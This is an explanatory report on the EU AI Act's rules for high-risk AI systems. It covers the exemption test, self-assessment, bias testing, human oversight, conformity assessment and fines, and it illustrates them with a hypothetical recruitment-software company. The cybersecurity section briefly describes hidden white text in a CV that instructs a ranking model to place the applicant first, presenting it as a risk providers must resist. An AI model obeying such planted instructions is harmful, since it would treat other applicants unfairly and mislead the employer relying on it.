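Material influence matters more as a separate test when several AI systems work together. The European Commission assesses linked systems and agents as a whole, so the parts cannot rely on the exemption if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual in a listed use, even if each part would meet one of the exemption's conditions on its own. For example, a recruitment product might use one agent to extract data from CVs, a second to look up qualifications and a third to draw up a shortlist. The first two might be exempt as separate products, but the combined product is high-risk.

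The Commission's draft may go too far in exempting part of a larger system only if that part is "genuinely separable" and does not feed into output that materially influences a case. Almost every preparatory tool feeds into something. If an employer connects one company's CV parser to another company's ranking system, the draft, read literally, could deny the parser the exemption even if its maker had no idea how the employer would use it. It would make more sense to judge the parser by the purpose its maker specified and to hold whoever combined the two systems responsible for the result.

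The four conditions are also hard to apply to agents. They require a provider to say in advance what task its system will perform, which is difficult when an agent chooses its own steps. The provider would probably have to restrict the agent's tools and permissions before it could credibly claim that the agent performs only a narrow task.

### Can providers judge themselves?

The most obvious objection to the exemption is that it lets providers decide whether the high-risk rules apply to them. Gasiola and colleagues describe how a provider could exploit this by collecting very little data about harm, finding no cases and concluding that the probability of harm is zero. If the Commission is right that no separate risk assessment is necessary, doing this would not help the provider. A provider would instead be tempted to misdescribe its system's task, for example by calling a ranking "sorting"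 or a recommendation "supplementary information".

Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment that the system is not high-risk before the system goes on the market or into service. Under the European Commission's draft, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile people. The provider must show this assessment to a market surveillance authority on request and register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages customers to check the database entry before they buy.

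Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can review a provider's classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system *to circumvent* those rules. This wording suggests that a provider that made an honest mistake would have to correct it but would not be fined for the misclassification itself. A detailed written assessment could therefore protect a provider from that fine even if its conclusion is wrong, because it is evidence of good faith.

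The *Digital Omnibus on AI* transferred some of this supervision to the Commission's AI Office. The Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority. This should help them challenge a doubtful exemption if they know the system exists.

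They are supposed to be able to find this out from the database. The Commission originally proposed using the Omnibus to abolish registration for exempted systems and keep only the written assessment. Legislators kept registration, but providers no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons or list the member states where the system is available. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes this as a simplification. The change saves providers very little work, because they still have to write down their reasons in the assessment. But it makes the database considerably less useful to outsiders, who can see which condition a provider relies on but not why. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are not public, so a visa applicant could not look up the software in the example above.

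The objection is therefore weak for systems that score or profile people, because their providers cannot lawfully use the exemption. It is much stronger for borderline systems, such as software that labels documents, which are independently checked only after they go on sale, and only if an authority decides to look. The Parliament's 2023 proposal would have sent every claim to an authority, but many of the notifications would have concerned trivial software and taken time away from riskier systems. Checks after sale could work as well if authorities do enough of them, but there will be no evidence until after the rules begin to apply in December 2027.

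## What providers of high-risk systems must do

The provider of a high-risk system must meet the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, run a quality management system, show that the system complies and keep monitoring it after the sale. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, and the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply because the software profiles people. If the provider launches it after the rules start on 2 December 2027, all of these duties apply, and the provider must meet most of them before the first sale.

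### Managing risk

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a cycle that the company repeats throughout the software's life. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the steps. The company first identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, it might find that the software marks applicants down for career gaps, which hurts women who took parental leave. It then evaluates these risks, including under foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone outside the top 20 without reading their applications. It adopts measures to deal with the risks and, after the sale, reviews them using data from customers.

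The company must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, for example by making the software ignore career gaps. If a risk remains, the company adds controls, such as a warning about unusually skewed shortlists, and gives customers information and possibly training. It must also test the software before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

Some risk will remain, and Article 9(5) requires that it "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who decides. In practice, the provider does, and there is no official method for calculating risk. The Lyon company might decide that women may be up to 10% less likely than equally qualified men to reach the shortlist. Setting the figure in advance stops the company from adjusting it to fit the results, but Article 9 sets no limit that would show whether 10% is too much. Discrimination law applies separately,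 so a customer could still lose a lawsuit over a risk the company had judged acceptable.

### Data and bias

The company trains its software on past applications and recruiters' decisions about them. Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the setting in which customers will use the software. French applications may not suit software used in Poland, for instance, because qualifications and job titles differ.

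Article 10 also requires the company to consider what its data are supposed to measure. Past hiring decisions show whom recruiters chose rather than who would have done the job best, so software that reproduces them accurately will also reproduce the recruiters' prejudices. The company must therefore look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

To check whether the software disadvantages disabled people or ethnic minorities, the company may need to know which applicants belong to those groups. EU data protection law treats health and ethnic origin as special categories of data and generally prohibits their use. Sex and age are not special categories, so checking for bias against women or older applicants is legally easier.

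The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the exception for bias detection from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The company may use special-category data for this purpose only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, use safeguards such as pseudonymisation, record its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Article 4a already applies, so the company can start testing for bias before the high-risk rules apply.

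The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers deployers of those systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI, but it does not require these new groups to look for bias. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended keeping the strict necessity test, according to the National Law Review, and the final text applies it to everyone.

Article 4a could make testing difficult because one of its conditions forbids other parties from receiving or accessing the data. An employer might hold data on applicants' ethnic origin, while the Lyon company has the expertise to test the software. Read literally, the condition would prevent the employer from sending the company any data the employer was processing under Article 4a, and the company from giving such data to an outside auditor. The employer might have to run the test itself, following the company's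 instructions.

### Documentation, logs and instructions

Before the sale, the company must prepare technical documentation showing how the software meets the requirements (Article 11). It can use a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to produce. The Omnibus extended this option from small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and meet the financial limits listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

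If the company builds its software on another firm's language model, it may not know enough about that model to complete the documentation. Article 25(4) requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide. Since the Omnibus, authorities can fine firms for breaching this duty.

Under Article 12, the software must record events automatically so that the company and its customers can trace problems. For a ranking tool, useful logs would include the software version, the scores and any changes a recruiter made. If an applicant complains, the logs could show whether the recruiter opened the application.

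Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that customers can understand. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. For example, if a recruitment system ranks applicants less reliably when their CVs are translated, the provider should tell recruiters this in the instructions.

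### Does human oversight work?

Article 14 requires the company to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. A recruiter must be able to understand the software's limits, interpret its rankings, override them and stop the software. The company can build some measures into the product, such as an explanation of each score, and leave others to the employer, such as reading a random sample of low-ranked applications. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must generally also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

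The evidence on whether such oversight prevents discrimination is discouraging. In an experiment for a 2025 study, the Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews also pointed to a need for guidance on when to override the AI. People may behave differently when real jobs and loans are at stake, but the participants were the kinds of professionals that Article 14 relies on.

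Discrimination is also hard to see in a single decision. A recruiter filling one vacancy may find a plausible reason for each low score, even if the software marks down older applicants across thousands of vacancies. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* against treating oversight as a panacea, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result.

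Article 14 requires the company to enable recruiters to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The company could respond with training, or with an interface that hides the scores until the recruiter has formed a view. But people who know about a bias can still be subject to it, and more accurate software may make the problem worse because its users trust it more and check it less. The software's design also cannot give recruiters more time or the authority to disagree with a ranking. The employer has to provide those, and Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company's statistical tests are likely to be a better safeguard against discrimination than a recruiter checking individual rankings.

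### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to define for software that ranks job applicants, because nobody learns how the rejected ones would have performed. A provider could measure how often the software's rankings match those of experienced recruiters, but a high score might only show that the software reproduces the recruiters' preferences.

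Robustness includes coping with errors and avoiding feedback loops. If the software keeps learning from recruiters' choices, and recruiters mostly choose the people it ranks highly, its earlier rankings will reinforce its later ones. Cybersecurity includes resisting inputs designed to deceive the model, such as white text that an applicant might hide in a CV with an instruction to rank them first. Software that meets the corresponding requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

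### Quality management

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures that assign responsibility for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reports. The system covers the organisation as well as the product, so the provider needs a rule on who may approve a new version and a record of each approval.

The quality management system should be proportionate to the company's size, but the company's products must still meet the same level of protection. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of the system, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. A small firm in Lyon would qualify if it were independent, but not if a large recruitment group owned it.

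### Who checks compliance before the sale?

Article 43 sets out different procedures for different systems:

| System | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics | Provider checks its own system |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body |
| Other Annex III biometrics | Notified body |
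| Products in Section A of Annex I | Procedure under the product's own sector law |

The Lyon company therefore checks its own software without a notified body, under a rule reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

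A notified body assessing a biometric system examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

Notified bodies that already assess products under sector law can also check the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a product also matches an Annex III use, the provider follows the procedure in the product's sector law.

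Once its software passes the conformity assessment, the Lyon company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. It then adds the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements, although in this case only the company itself has checked that it does. It also registers itself and the software in the EU database.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider planned and documented them in advance. A provider could describe a monthly update in its original documentation, but a new feature that scored video interviews would probably need a new assessment.

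### After the sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use. The Commission must publish guidance on this, including a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027. Providers must correct systems that do not comply and, where necessary, withdraw or recall them.

The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the provider might have to report that its software systematically rejected older applicants, even though nobody was physically hurt.

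Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is *lower*, and the Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps. The maximum fine would be €240,000 for the Lyon company if its turnover is €8 million, and €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. Giving authorities misleading information carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1%, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

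Some customers must also assess the software's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance. A city council recruiting staff would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version.

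### How many requirements deal with AI itself?

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, tried to establish how much of Articles 9 to 15 concerns problems particular to AI. They divided the text along the Act's own paragraphs and points, split any that contained several obligations, and removed statements that did not impose requirements on providers or deployers. Four raters then sorted the remaining 87 by their main content:

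| Article | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: Data | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: Logs | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: Instructions | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: Human oversight | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Only 31% of the requirements directly address AI-specific risks. The researchers identified 40 such risks in the text, including unrepresentative data, automation bias and data poisoning, but they stress that a provider cannot treat the list as complete. Article 9 also makes the provider responsible for other foreseeable risks. For example, the Lyon company would have to consider what happens when the job market changes and its training data no longer resemble current applications, a problem the researchers say the requirements do not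 explicitly address.

The count understates how demanding the process duties are. One of the 18 in Article 9, to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, could require the company to redesign its whole product. The classification also depends on the judgement of four raters, who all worked in AI at the same institution and agreed least about which requirements were AI-specific. Still, the finding shows how much depends on the quality of the provider's own risk assessment. A company could hold every required meeting and complete every document but still overlook the main way its software discriminates.

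### The missing standards

Harmonised standards, which are voluntary, should make the vague terms in the requirements more concrete. For instance, a standard on data quality could describe how to test whether the Lyon company's data are "sufficiently representative".

According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only the standard on quality management. The rest were still under development. The published standard gives a presumption of compliance only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. The European Parliament briefing of 21 October does not mention such a reference, so a provider should check for one before relying on the standard.

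The delay matters most for biometrics. A provider of facial recognition software can assess its own system only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering the requirements. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 41* page explains that the Commission can adopt common specifications if standards are late or inadequate. The Lyon company may assess its own software with or without standards, so their absence gives it more room to interpret the requirements in its own favour.

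### The dispute over self-assessment

The case against self-assessment is that the company has an interest in the result. It chooses how to measure bias, decides how much is acceptable and confirms that it has met its own threshold. This allows the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. Even an honest company may miss a problem because the people checking the software share the assumptions of those who built it.

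Recital 125 of the Act defends self-assessment, at least initially, on the grounds that professional certifiers have more experience with product safety and that other high-risk systems pose different kinds of risk. A notified body used to testing pressure vessels may be of little help in assessing whether recruitment is fair. Requiring outside checks for every system could also create long queues. Without such checks, authorities can still demand the documentation, order corrections and impose fines. Employers must tell applicants when they use high-risk AI to help make decisions about them. Applicants can then complain to an authority and, if the resulting decision significantly affects them, ask the employer for an explanation.

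These are good reasons not to require a notified body everywhere yet, but they do not resolve the concern about thresholds. An applicant who challenges a rejection may not know that the company had accepted a 10% disadvantage for women. Common test methods and published results would help, and so would random inspections by authorities with enough staff to repeat the tests. The Commission can also extend third-party assessment to more Annex III systems through delegated acts, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

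### Cost and duplication

Industry objects that the duties are expensive and often repeat existing ones. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large manufacturer may already have one, but the Lyon company might have to recover the whole cost from a single product.

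These estimates predate the final Act, and according to the Omnibus recitals, missing standards and late national preparations made the burden heavier than expected. The simplified rules should help small companies, but some of the work would be necessary even without the Act. For example, a company selling recruitment software would still need to test it for discrimination.

The complaint about duplication is stronger for regulated products. A medical device manufacturer already manages risks, keeps technical documentation and reports incidents under sector law. The Omnibus recitals state in response that the AI Act addresses AI-specific risks, such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour, without duplicating product law. Manufacturers may combine the two sets of procedures and keep a single set of technical documentation. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how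 to do this. It must also ask the standards bodies for standards that cover both sets of rules. Those joint standards are supposed to build on the AI Act standards, most of which do not yet exist.
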